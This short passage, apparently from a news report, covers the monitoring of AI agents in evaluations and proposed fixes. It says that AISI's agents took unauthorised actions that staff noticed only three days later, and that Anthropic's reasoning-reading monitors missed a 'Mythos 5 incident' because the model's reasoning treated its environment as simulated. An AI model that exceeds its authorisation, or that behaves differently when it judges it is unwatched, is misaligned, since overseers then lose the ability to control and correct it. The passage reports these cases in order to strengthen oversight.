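At the university, a person watched every agent throughout. This is practical for a handful of runs but much harder for 122. AISI's agents began unauthorised actions on 25 July, and its security staff noticed on 28 July. Automatic monitors can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. AISI is now introducing live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that agents can solve each task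 by the intended route. Network controls are probably the most dependable of these, because they can block an outside address however the agent or its monitor classifies it.
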